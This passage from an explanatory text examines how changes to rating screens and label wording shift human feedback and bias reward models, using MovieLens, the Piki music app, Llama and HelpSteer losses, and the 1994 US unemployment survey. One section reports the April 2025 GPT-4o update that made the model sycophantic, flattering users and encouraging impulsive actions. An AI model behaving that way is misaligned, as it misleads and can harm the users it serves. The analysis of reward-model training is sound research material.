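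Many labels can change while the mean, median and standard deviation stay steady. The early dataset, MovieLens 1M, has about a million ratings from April 2000 to February 2003. RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 1M Details* reports that 5.6 per cent of the ratings are one star, 10.8 per cent two, 26.1 per cent three and 34.9 per cent four, which leaves 22.6 per cent for five. The mean is 3.58 stars and the standard deviation is 1.12.

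Now suppose that half stars had been available for the same ratings. A fifth of the ratings from one to four stars move up by half a star, and another fifth move down by half a star. A fifth of the five-star ratings move down to 4.5. With these invented fractions, 35 per cent of all labels would change. The mean would fall only to 3.56, the standard deviation would rise to 1.13 and the median would stay at four, so all three would look flat on a chart.

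Individual films could still be affected. If people round to the nearest available step, films they think are worth 3.6 and 4.4 stars both get four on the old scale, but 3.5 and 4.5 on the new one. The average of the two is four on both scales. A four also covers a narrower range on the new scale, from 3.75 to 4.25 instead of 3.5 to 4.5.

If the move to half stars had raised every rating by half a star and nothing else had changed, GroupLens would not have seen a stable chart. But a redesign can make generous users stricter and strict users more generous, or raise some films' ratings and lower others', without changing the overall average.

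Half stars may really have made little difference, which would fit the finding in *Is seeing believing?* that people rate fairly consistently across scales. Comparing the same people's ratings of similar films just before and after the change would test this better than the monthly chart. This may be difficult on MovieLens, where many people enter most of their ratings soon after they join and so have few on one of the two scales.

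### Waiting times in a music app

The music app Piki provides more detailed evidence because its designers changed the rating screen and then ran a randomised trial. Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023) analysed both in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*.

Piki plays 30-second clips of music videos, repeating each one until the user presses "dislike", "like" or "super-like" to hear the next. Users can't search for songs. Super-liked songs go into a playlist that users can export. Some users choose to receive small payments for rating, which gives them a reason to click through clips quickly.

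Until 21 February 2021, Piki users could press any rating button as soon as a clip began. Piki then made them wait three seconds before they could press "dislike", six before "like" and twelve before "super-like". The wording and number of options stayed the same, but positive ratings now took longer to give than negative ones.

#### Before and after the timers

Shahout and colleagues compared the six months before the change with the six months after, leaving out users and songs with fewer than ten ratings. The share of dislikes rose, and the share of users who liked every song they heard fell from about 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

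They then tested whether ratings had become more informative about the songs. They scored a dislike as 0, a like as 1 and a super-like as 2, and predicted each rating from two averages: the same user's ratings of other songs and other users' ratings of the same song. A rise of one standard deviation in the song's average went with a rise in the predicted rating of 0.065 before the timers and 0.114 after. For the user's own average, the effect hardly changed and was about 0.28 after the timers. Ratings therefore still depended more on the user than on the song, though the song mattered more than before.

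A single rating is noisy, so they also split each song's ratings into two halves and used the first half to predict the song's average in the second. In the period with timers, the second-half average was again more closely related to how generous the raters were (0.48) than to the first-half average (0.30). The timers made no statistically significant difference in this test.

The before-and-after comparison uses different sets of raters. The earlier data include 396 users with about 356 ratings each, and the later data include 1,071 users with about 94 each. At least 675 of the later users are therefore absent from the earlier data, and some of the shift could come from pickier newcomers.

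Another measurement suggests that existing users changed too. Shahout and colleagues calculated the correlation between users' averages in one month and their averages in the next, and found that it dipped when the timers arrived. If the timers had lowered everyone's average by the same amount, the correlation would have stayed the same, because the gaps between users would not have changed. The dip suggests that the timers affected some people much more than others.

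#### The randomised trial

In the later trial, the researchers varied only the wait for the "like" button, which became available after three, six or nine seconds. "Dislike" always became available after three seconds and "super-like" after twelve. After they excluded people and songs with fewer than ten ratings, the groups had 389, 308 and 375 users.

The shares in the table are inferred from a simulation that Shahout and colleagues calibrated to the trial. They set two thresholds for each group to reproduce its mix of ratings, and the shares assume that those thresholds are cumulative proportions. The last row shows how much users' average scores varied, which they measured directly.

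| | "Like" after 3 s | After 6 s | After 9 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dislike | 40.3% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| Like | 48.2% | 42.3% | 40.3% |
| Super-like | 11.6% | 14.9% | 17.3% |
| Average score (0–2) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Variance between users | 0.092 | 0.107 | 0.121 |

Likes fell by about eight percentage points between the shortest and the longest wait, but the average score hid most of this change, rising by less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 2. Most of the lost likes became super-likes. Shahout and colleagues suggest that people who had already waited nine seconds for "like" were more willing to wait another three for "super-like".

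In the trial, the variance between users rose with the wait for "like". The first and last groups differ by about 2.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the increase is much less clear for songs that the app picked at random. By contrast, the study reports less variation between users after the launch in 2021. Both results can be true, because every group in the trial had some timers, whereas users in 2020 could rate at once. Only the before-and-after comparison therefore supports the claim that introducing timers made users more alike.

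There was some evidence that the longest wait made individual ratings more informative. The figure for the song's average was 0.168 with a nine-second wait and 0.132 with a three-second wait, but the groups did not differ significantly in the split-half test. The median user in each group gave between 61 and 66 ratings, so the longer wait did not noticeably reduce participation.

More informative ratings may not produce better recommendations. In the simulation calibrated to the trial, the mix of ratings from the three-second group produced the recommendations that best matched users' true preferences. Every simulated user used the buttons in the same way, so the simulation left out the differences between users that the timers were meant to reduce.

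The timers probably changed both people's judgements and how they recorded them. Someone who has to listen for six seconds may notice a chorus she would otherwise have skipped, and come to like the song. Someone else may like the song as much as before but press "dislike" because it is the fastest way to the next clip, so his label partly records impatience. We can't separate these effects using only the share of presses each of the three buttons received.

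### Statistics to monitor

A company can guard against misleading averages by tracking other statistics. The table gives invented examples in which the average score or win rate stays the same.

| Statistic | Example of a change | Possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category shares | Dislike, like and super-like go from 30/40/30 to 40/20/40 | The middle option takes more effort or has a new description |
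| Tie rate | Ties rise from 10% to 30%, and the other votes stay evenly split | Differences are harder to see, or the tie button is more prominent |
| Left-right choices | Raters pick the left-hand answer 54% of the time instead of 50% | The layout draws attention to one side |
| Agreement between raters | Two raters give an item the same label 68% of the time instead of 82% | Raters make more mistakes or interpret the question differently |
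| Answer time | The median falls from 40 seconds to 25 | Raters read less, or the screen is easier to use |
| Consistency on repeated items | A rater repeats her earlier label 75% of the time instead of 85% | Raters are less careful, or their opinions are less settled |

A smaller screen could reduce agreement between raters by making details harder to see, even if the overall share of thumbs-up ratings stays the same. In a simple example, half of the items are good and get a thumbs-up from 90 per cent of raters, while the other half are poor and get one from 10 per cent. Two raters then agree on an item with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. On the smaller screen, those shares might become 80 and 20 per cent. The overall share of thumbs-up ratings is still 50 per cent, but agreement falls to $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

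Left-right choices are informative only if the screen places the two answers at random. Better answers then appear equally often on each side, so a persistent preference for the left must come from the layout or from raters' habits.

Most of these statistics can change for reasons other than the interface. For example, raters work faster as they gain experience. Tracking the statistics on a fixed set of items makes them easier to interpret.

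Watching more statistics also means more false alarms. If the six were independent and a company tested each one weekly at the 5 per cent level, it would get at least one false alarm in about 26 per cent of weeks when nothing had changed.

### How many labels a small shift requires

Even with a known date and no drift, small shifts take many labels to detect. Suppose that raters pick the longer of two answers 50 per cent of the time on the old screen and 52 per cent on the new one. For a simple comparison of the two rates, the number of labels needed on each side is approximately

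$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. A test at the 5 per cent level has $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift (the test's *power*) requires $z_{\text{power}} = 0.84$. With the rates in the example,

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2500+0.2496)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800.$$

The company therefore needs about 9,800 labels from each screen to detect a two-point shift. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 39,000, because the shift is squared in the denominator. If the company tests six statistics instead of one, and corrects for this by dividing the 5 per cent significance level by six, it needs about 15,100 labels from each screen to detect a two-point shift.

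The formula treats every label as independent, but labels from the same person tend to resemble each other. If each rater contributes 50 labels and the correlation between any two of a rater's labels is 0.02, the requirement is multiplied by $1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98$, to about 19,400. Adding labels from the same few raters therefore helps less than adding the same number from new raters.

Allowing for a trend also takes more data, because a regression discontinuity with straight lines needs about four times as many labels as a comparison of averages with the same power. A company that collects 2,000 independent comparisons a day could compare averages after five days on each side, but would need about 20 days on each side for a regression discontinuity.

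## What mixed labels do to a trained reward model

If a company misses an interface change, or decides it is too small to matter, the old and new labels end up in one training set. The resulting error in the reward model depends on whether the change adds an offset to every rating, makes raters more or less careful, or draws their attention to different qualities. These errors can be derived from the training losses, but nobody seems to have tested them by changing only the rating screen and retraining a language model's reward model. The closest experiments compare ways of using preference strength, or train reward models on labels from several sources.

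### An offset in the ratings

Some reward models for chatbots learn directly from ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one at NVIDIA to predict annotators' ratings of an answer's helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Their best model trained from scratch on pairwise choices scored 92.7.

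Suppose that a new interface adds $\delta$ stars to every rating and changes nothing else. An answer of quality $q$ then gets the rating

$$y = q + \delta V + \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is 1 on the new interface and 0 on the old one, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Now take a feature that has no effect on quality, such as bulleted lists. Lists appear in 20 per cent of the answers rated on the old interface and 60 per cent of those rated on the new one, perhaps because the company had also updated its chatbot. Each interface supplies half of the ratings.

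The reward model sees the lists but not $V$. If average quality is the same with and without lists, its estimate of what a list is worth is

$$\hat w = \delta\,[P(V{=}1\mid F{=}1) - P(V{=}1\mid F{=}0)] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(F,V)}{\operatorname{Var}(F)}\,\delta = \frac{0.10}{0.24}\,\delta \approx 0.42\,\delta,$$

where $F$ is 1 for an answer with lists. Three-quarters of the answers with lists come from the new interface, but only a third of those without, so lists get credit for 42 per cent of the offset.

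A real reward model uses many features at once, and it can attribute part of the offset to each feature that became more common with the new interface. If the features together identify which period an answer comes from, the model can add nearly the whole offset to the scores of new-style answers. If the new interface makes raters stricter, $\delta$ is negative and the model penalises those features instead.

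Even a small error of this kind can noticeably change a chatbot's behaviour. When developers train a language model against the reward model, they usually penalise it for moving far from its starting point. The ideal result of that training gives answer $x$ the probability

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is its probability under the starting model, $r(x)$ is its score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With an offset of 0.12 stars, the size of the Netflix jump, a list is worth 0.05 stars to the reward model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model uses lists in 40 per cent of its answers, the trained model uses them in 52 per cent, although raters never showed any liking for lists.

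### Why pairwise choices are safer, and when they are not

An offset that raises the scores of both answers on the screen equally cancels out, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that Bradley–Terry probabilities stay the same when the scores of all answers to a prompt shift by any amount that depends only on the prompt.

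The offset does not cancel when developers pair ratings from different periods. Suppose an older answer to a prompt got 3.8 stars on the old interface, where a newer answer would have gotten 3.7. If the new interface adds 0.3 stars, the newer answer gets 4.0 and becomes the "chosen" one.

Converting ratings to pairs can also make a small offset matter more, because it keeps the order of the two ratings and discards the distance between them. Take pairs of one old and one new answer, equally good, so that the offset alone decides which is chosen. With the same shares of lists as before, only the new answer has lists in 48 per cent of these pairs, and only the old one in 8 per cent. When one answer has lists and the other does not, the one with lists therefore wins 86 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score advantage of 1.79 for lists, whether the offset was half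 a star or a hundredth. (This is the extreme case. Noise in real ratings would decide some of the pairs and shrink the advantage.)

Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that preference pairs converted from ratings were "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry models, though the reasons may have nothing to do with dates. Their annotators rated two answers separately and then compared them. Among pairs with the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one answer 45.5 per cent of the time, and conversion loses that preference. In *Peering Through Preferences*, described earlier, conversion turned 57.4 per cent of pairs into ties.

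Thumbs-up data is exposed to offsets too, because each answer is labeled on its own. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared three reward models trained on a public dataset of helpfulness preferences. One learned from pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, one from pairs with a loss that treats each answer as good or bad, and one from the answers with the pairs broken up. The Bradley–Terry model did best. An interface change, which the experiment did not test, would probably widen the difference, since only the Bradley–Terry loss cancels an offset shared by both answers in a pair.

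### A change in noise

A larger screen may help raters see differences that they used to miss. The Bradley–Terry model represents this as a larger *slope*, the number that multiplies every score gap before the formula turns the gap into a probability. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) examines the opposite case, in which raters become noisier. Doubling the noise is the same as halving every gap, so raters who used to label a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time do so only 75 per cent of the time. The paper proposes a method for correcting faulty reward functions and tests it with simulated raters in a small grid world. Increasing the noise by a tenth did not affect the method, but doubling it made the method perform worse.

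Suppose answer A is better than answer B by one point, and the slope is 1 on the old screen and 2 on the new one. Raters pick A 73 per cent of the time on the old screen and 88 per cent on the new. In an equal mix of the two sets of labels, A wins 80.6 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model learns a gap of 1.42 between the answers.

Pooling averages the choice rates, not the slopes, so the result is not 1.5. For a true gap of 3, the same mix gives a learned gap of 3.67, or only 1.22 per point. No single slope fits all the pooled data. *MiCRo* (2025) makes a similar point about groups of people with different preferences, whose pooled choices follow a mixture of Bradley–Terry models that one reward function cannot capture.

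If two rating screens differ only in how noisy their labels are, mixing those labels does not make the worse answer rank above the better one, as long as both screens contribute to every kind of comparison in the same proportions. The better answer wins more than half of the time on each screen, so it also wins more than half of the time in the mixture.

Mixing labels from the old and new screens causes problems when the proportions differ between subjects. If 90 per cent of the coding labels come from the old screen and 90 per cent of the cooking labels from the new one, a true one-point gap between two answers becomes a gap of 1.08 in the reward model's scores for coding and 1.86 for cooking. Under the formula for the trained language model, the log-odds of the better answer rise in proportion to this gap, so training favours better recipes about 1.7 times as strongly as equally large improvements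 in code. Some training algorithms divide the scores for each prompt by their spread, which removes most of this imbalance.

Rescaling does not help if the imbalance is between qualities that trade off within one answer. Suppose that coding comparisons mostly teach the reward model about correctness, and cooking comparisons mostly teach it about clarity. It then undervalues correctness relative to clarity everywhere. An answer that is one point more correct than its rival but 0.7 points less clear should win by 0.3. With the proportions above, the reward model adds 1.08 for the extra correctness and subtracts 1.32 for the missing clarity, so it scores the rival higher.

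The slope can also differ between people. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator a separate slope to represent commitment, from 0 for someone who labels at random to 1 for someone fully committed. A redesign that attracts less committed raters would lower the average slope, even if nobody changed how they rate.

### A change in what raters notice

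If the new interface leads raters to weigh qualities differently, pooling labels from the old and new interfaces can reverse the order the reward model learns. In the earlier example, answer A was more accurate and answer B more thorough. A scored 0.09 higher than B when accuracy had 70 per cent of the weight, and 0.12 lower when it had 40 per cent. Multiplying these differences by ten gives Bradley–Terry gaps of 0.9 and −1.2, so raters pick A 71 per cent of the time on the old interface and 23 per cent on the new.

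When half the labels come from each interface, A wins 47 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks B slightly higher. It would have ranked A higher if less than 44 per cent of the labels had come from the new interface.

Buying more labels in the same proportions does not help. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of A's share is about 1.6 percentage points, so an analyst could not be sure that A's share was below half. With 100,000, the standard error is about 0.16 points, and B's lead looks certain even though it still comes from the mix.

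Random noise affects a reward model differently from an interface change. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated choices from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6 per cent of them differed from the choice a noiseless judge would make. The predicted relationship between data and performance still held, although the fit was slightly worse, and the study suggests that the noise averages out with more comparisons. Random errors on a pair go in both directions, in proportions that the training loss already allows for, whereas an interface change moves the labels on the same kind of pair in the same direction each time.

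A little correct data at the end of training may not be enough to repair the damage from incorrect labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a case of linear regression. The model is trained first on a large dataset whose labels are off by a fixed amount whenever one particular feature is positive, and then on a small, correct dataset. Under certain conditions, some error remains however large the first dataset grows and however small the fixed amount is. The second dataset has too few examples, relative to the number of features, to undo what the model learned from the incorrect labels. Because the proof relies on a constructed case, it does not show that fine-tuning a real reward model would fail.

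### When the words on the scale enter the loss

Developers usually discard the strength of a preference before training. When they use it, each phrase on the scale corresponds to a number in the training loss.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used a *margin*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r - m).$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Meta tried two sets of margins. In the larger set, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. A stronger label trains the reward model to put the two scores further apart. The margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference, and the larger set improved it further. Meta dropped the margin term in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) because the benefit diminished as it collected more data.

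Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m\log\sigma(r_c - r_r),$$

with $m$ equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" pair then counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" one. On the same data, this *scaled* loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 for both the ordinary loss and the margin. NVIDIA used it again for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

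A third option, *soft labels*, replaces each phrase with a target probability, such as 75 per cent for "slightly better" and 85 per cent for "better".

The table shows what happens if a company rewords its scale and a rater who would have pressed "better" now presses "slightly better". The reward model currently scores the chosen answer 1.2 points above the other. Each number, calculated from the formulas, shows how strongly training widens that gap.

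| Loss | "Better" | "Slightly better" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Scaled | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Soft labels | 0.08 | −0.02 |

With soft labels, the new wording even reverses the direction of the training update. The current reward gap gives the chosen answer a 77 per cent chance of winning. That is below the target for "better", so training widens the gap, but above the target for "slightly better", so training narrows it.

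When raters disagree, the scaled loss can also change which answer the reward model scores higher. Suppose 60 per cent of raters call A "better" and 40 per cent call B "better". After the rewording, A's supporters switch to "slightly better" and B's do not, perhaps because A has better style while B corrects an error. A "better" vote has twice the weight of a "slightly better" vote, so B now has 80 of the 140 weighted votes, and the learned gap goes from 0.41 in A's favour to 0.29 in B's.

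No pair in the HelpSteer2 data has mixed labels on the winner, because NVIDIA averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those labels were too far apart or averaged close to zero. The wording of the labels affects how much each pair counts, so subjects in which annotators tend to say "slightly better" have less influence on the reward model.

The wording of preference-strength labels can affect a reward model even when its loss ignores strength. For Llama 3, Meta removed pairs with similar responses before training. If a filter like this relies on annotators' grades, rewording "slightly better" changes which pairs the reward model is trained on.

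Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that developers choose all these numbers by hand and have to retune them whenever the number or definition of the levels changes. They instead apply the threshold model to score gaps, estimating the reward model and the cutpoints between the phrases from the same data, so nobody has to choose a number for "slightly better". With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, their method scored 84.3 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 80.2 for the margin, 75.7 for the scaled loss and 72.2 for soft labels. The ranking varied with the language model and dataset, and the scaled loss sometimes scored highest, so it is not settled which method uses the grades best.

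Afsharrad and colleagues also tested their method with corrupted labels. In one test, they moved labels one level up or down with equal probability, and the score stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent even when every label had moved. They call this *systematic shift noise* and conclude that the learned cutpoints absorb systematic biases, but the random moves produced no overall shift. A reworded scale would more likely move most labels the same way. Learned cutpoints could probably handle that if all the data came from the new scale. With a mixture, one set of cutpoints would have to fit both scales, which the researchers did not test.

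### Reward models trained on several kinds of labels

Developers often combine preference data from different sources. *Skywork-Reward-V2* mentions two strong families of open reward models trained on Preference 700K, which draws on eight sources.

Driss and colleagues ran some of the most direct experiments on mixed labels. They trained a small reward model on 155,577 votes from Arena, the public comparison site, then tested it on pairs of answers about mathematics, science and coding. The labels for these pairs came from qualified annotators who followed a rubric or from automatic checks of the answers. The model's average loss was 0.663, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every answer the same score, so it had learned little about these preferences from the Arena votes.

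The votes contained useful information. The loss fell to 0.557 when the researchers weighted each vote to improve results on a separate sample of the technical pairs. But the technical pairs differ from Arena's in subject and in who labelled them and how, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

Another of their comparisons keeps the type of material the same. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label the Arena pairs and trained reward models on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 Gemini labels, and on both together. The human votes alone gave the best results. Adding the Gemini labels with equal weight did not improve the results, even though it more than tripled the training set. This is good evidence that labels from a different process may not help even when they are plentiful. But replacing people with a language model is a much bigger change than redesigning a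 screen, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about interfaces.

*Peering Through Preferences* comes closer to an interface change because it varied the feedback format. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on direct choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. The evaluation format (choices or ratings) determined whether the choice-trained model's picks looked better. This inconsistency remained when the researchers converted the ratings to pairs and trained both reward models the same way, so it came from the labels, not the training method.

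Benchmarks for reward models have the same problem, because their correct answers are also labels. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with an earlier one from Skywork on a difficult part of RewardBench. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other where people had supplied the correct answers, but Skywork's model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had supplied them. Wang and colleagues suggest that Skywork's model had learned to predict GPT-4's judgements because its training data included some of them. This is plausible, but the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

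### New screens, new models and new instructions

The bulleted-list example assumed that a feature became more common at the same time as the interface changed. The usual way of collecting preference data makes such coincidences likely.

Lambert says that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A new model therefore needs new labels. Buyers may also revise their instructions during the early batches, though they expect to discard a larger share of that early data because of quality problems. A new batch can therefore change both the answers and the instructions.

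Meta's reports describe several such changes. For Llama 2, Meta collected preferences in batches, 14 by Lambert's count, and annotators moved from relatively simple prompts to more complex ones. For Llama 3, it added a step in which annotators could edit the answer they had chosen, which produced a third answer that ranked above the other two. Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model on all of its preference data except pairs with similar responses.

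If every answer in the new batch has a feature that no answer in the old batch had, the reward model attributes both the entire offset and any real improvement in the answers to that feature. The ratings alone are not enough to separate the two. Regression discontinuity has the same limitation when the rating screen changes on the same day as the model producing the answers.

Comparing two answers from the same batch protects against the offset but not against a change in what annotators are asked to judge. Suppose new instructions ask annotators to favour concise answers just as a new model starts to write longer ones. Most pairs involving long answers would then be labelled under the new instructions. The reward model might learn to penalise only the new model's style of long answer, because its training data would contain few older long answers judged for concision.

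### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which changing the sources of feedback apparently contributed to worse behaviour. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

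According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how OpenAI handled memory and fresh data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI says the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

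The update changed how much ChatGPT users' thumbs ratings influenced training, not the rating interface. Users already had the thumbs buttons, and OpenAI does not mention any change to their wording or layout.

The arithmetic is similar to that of pooling labels. Suppose that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.0 point higher. If thumbs have 30 per cent of the weight, the candid answer wins by $0.7 \times 0.6 - 0.3 \times 1.0 = 0.12$. At 40 per cent, it loses by 0.04. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published its weights, or a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.)

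Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But these user trials measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they would tend to favour the same agreeable answers as the new reward signal. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

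## Collecting labels so that an interface change can be measured

The published Netflix ratings include dates but no information about the screen on which people entered them, so nobody outside Netflix can say what changed in March 2004. A company that collects feedback today can easily avoid this problem by storing a description of the interface with every label. If it also plans a comparison before it changes the interface, it can measure the effect directly instead of inferring it from trends.

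### What to store with each label

The table shows an invented record of one comparison between two answers about descaling a kettle.

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Recorded label | Left answer slightly better |
| Interface version | 12 (fingerprint 9f3a61) |
| Question | "Which answer would help you more?" |
| Options | Left much better, left slightly better, about the same, right slightly better, right much better |
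| Instructions | Guidelines 3.1 |
| Answer order | Answer 5521 on the left, 5518 on the right, placed at random |
| Displayed information | Reference notes, set 7 |
| Rater | R-0412 |
| Model version | M-3 for both answers |
| Time | Shown 14 September 2026 at 10:32:05, answered at 10:33:10 |
| Device | Phone, screen 390 pixels wide |
| Assignment | Random, half of all raters on version 12 |

A version number can miss changes, because a designer who considers a new wording cosmetic may not update the number. Software can catch these changes by computing a hash, a short code calculated from the full definition of the screen. In practice, the hash changes whenever anyone alters even one word. It shows that the screen changed but not how, so the record also needs the wording itself.

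The fingerprint stays the same when the same page appears on a smaller screen, so the device needs its own field. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) changed devices in its national writing test, which eighth-graders took on laptops in 2011 and on tablets with attached keyboards in 2017. There was little research on whether the device mattered, so NCES ran a separate study to find out.

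The assignment field records how the rater came to use this version of the interface. Without it, an analyst cannot tell whether the raters who used the new screen were a randomly chosen half or a group that volunteered to try it.

A training program can use these fields to refuse a careless mixture. Suppose a team submits 30,000 labels from version 11, 18,500 from version 12 and 1,500 with no version. The program could then take four steps:

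1. It sets aside the 1,500 unmarked labels. Someone may be able to date them from release notes. Otherwise they become a version of their own, called "unknown".
2. It counts the versions. There are two, so it stops until the team states how it will handle them, for instance by training on version 12 alone.
3. It counts the labels for each combination of interface, model and subject. If every answer from model M-3 has labels from version 12 only, it warns the team that the screen and the model changed together.
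4. It saves the counts with the trained reward model, so that anyone who notices odd behaviour a year later can look up the mixture.

These steps reveal a mixture, but to find out whether the two versions produce different labels, the company has to collect labels on both.

### Three designs for a planned change

In a *parallel run*, a second team of raters works with the new interface while the regular team keeps the old one. Both teams work during the same weeks, so preference drift should affect them equally. The company can also find faults in the new interface before relying on it. But it has to pay for a second operation, with its own raters and often its own managers. Any difference between the teams, or in how closely their managers supervise them, becomes part of the measured effect.

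Random assignment deals with this weakness. Within a single operation, software randomly assigns each rater to the old or the new screen, and the difference between the two groups' average labels estimates the effect of the whole redesign on this kind of rater and material. The company would have bought most of these labels anyway, so the main drawback is that some come from a screen it is about to retire. It can keep that share small. With 10,000 independent labels, collecting 2,000 on the old screen instead of 5,000 makes the standard error of the estimate only 25 per cent larger.

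The groups can still diverge after assignment, for instance if strict raters find the new screen tedious and quit, so the company should check how many people in each group finish their work. It also has to decide whether to randomise raters or individual comparisons. Randomising comparisons needs fewer labels for the same precision, but a rater who alternates between two screens may carry habits from one to the other.

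To see which items' ratings changed, the company needs *bridge items*, which raters judge under both interfaces, because a difference in overall averages does not show this. If 500 answers each have an average rating from both interfaces, the analyst can check whether the two sets of ratings rank the answers in the same order, allowing for noise, to tell whether the redesign changed only the scores or also the ranking.

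Bridge items cost extra because the company pays twice for labels on the same material. They also become less useful over time, since answers from a two-year-old chatbot may not help much in measuring how the new screen affects ratings of the current chatbot.

When the same people label the items on both screens, some will remember their earlier labels and repeat them. Suppose the new screen would change a rater's label on 10 per cent of items, but she remembers and repeats 40 per cent of her earlier labels. The analyst will then see changes on only 6 per cent of items. A longer gap between sessions weakens memory but gives preferences more time to drift. Using different raters for each screen removes the memory problem, but the analyst must then compare average labels for each item and needs enough raters per item to make those averages precise.

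Raters may also behave differently the second time because they are tired or know the task better. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*: half the raters start with the old screen and half with the new one. Let $\delta$ be the effect of the new screen in stars and $s$ the amount by which second ratings exceed first ones. The new rating minus the old is $\delta + s$ for raters who start with the old screen and $\delta - s$ for the others, so the average is $\delta$. Counterbalancing does not correct for memory, which shrinks the measured effect in both halves.

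One more group should label the same items twice on the old screen, to measure how often labels change without a redesign. If 12 per cent of labels change between two sessions on the old screen and 20 per cent change between the old screen and the new one, the redesign accounts for only about eight percentage points.

The designs work well together. A company can randomly assign raters to the two screens and mix the same few hundred bridge items into both groups' work. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, and the bridge items show where the labels differ.

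### The 1994 redesign of the US unemployment survey

Official statisticians have long experience with this problem. The US Current Population Survey, which provides the official unemployment rate, interviews about 60,000 households a month. In January 1994, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau introduced a new questionnaire for the survey, the first major rewording since 1967, and moved the interviews from mostly paper forms to computers.

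From July 1992 to December 1993, they ran the new method in parallel, using separate interviewers and another 12,000 households a month. These households had a higher unemployment rate than those in the regular survey. BLS estimated that the redesign would raise measured unemployment by 0.45 percentage points, which it rounded to 0.5. This was a large effect, since the official rate for 1993 was 6.8 per cent.

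When the regular survey moved to the new method, BLS switched the parallel households to the old one until May 1994. If the new method had caused the gap, the parallel survey should now have had the lower rate. It still had the higher one. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, therefore estimated two effects: $m$ for the new method, and $p$ for anything else that was different about the parallel survey. The gap between the parallel and the regular survey is then

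$$\text{before January 1994: } p + m, \qquad \text{from January 1994: } p - m.$$

The estimated effect of the method, $m$, was 0.079 points, and that of the parallel survey, $p$, was 0.41. These values imply gaps of about 0.49 before the switch ($p + m$) and 0.33 after it ($p - m$). The standard error of $m$ was 0.076, so the true effect of the method could easily be zero but is very unlikely to be half a point. Adding 0.5 to every older figure, as the first estimate suggested, would have overcorrected by about 0.4 points.

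The extra 0.41 points may have come from management. Some supervisors said in focus groups that interviewers on the regular survey had more households to cover, and so less time to follow up with those that did not respond at first. The parallel survey also sampled households differently, and everyone involved knew it was an experiment. A team piloting a new rating screen could easily differ from the regular raters in the same ways, with fewer tasks each and a manager who watches the results closely.

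The revised estimate depends on each method having worked the same way before and after January. This is open to doubt because 88 per cent of the households in each survey had already answered questions under the other method when the switch came, and they may have kept their old habits. Polivka and Miller expected such a carry-over to make the gap shrink or change sign between January and May, but it did neither. They also cite a separate estimate, based on payroll and unemployment-insurance data, that the changes in method and weighting together moved the rate by about 0.08 points.

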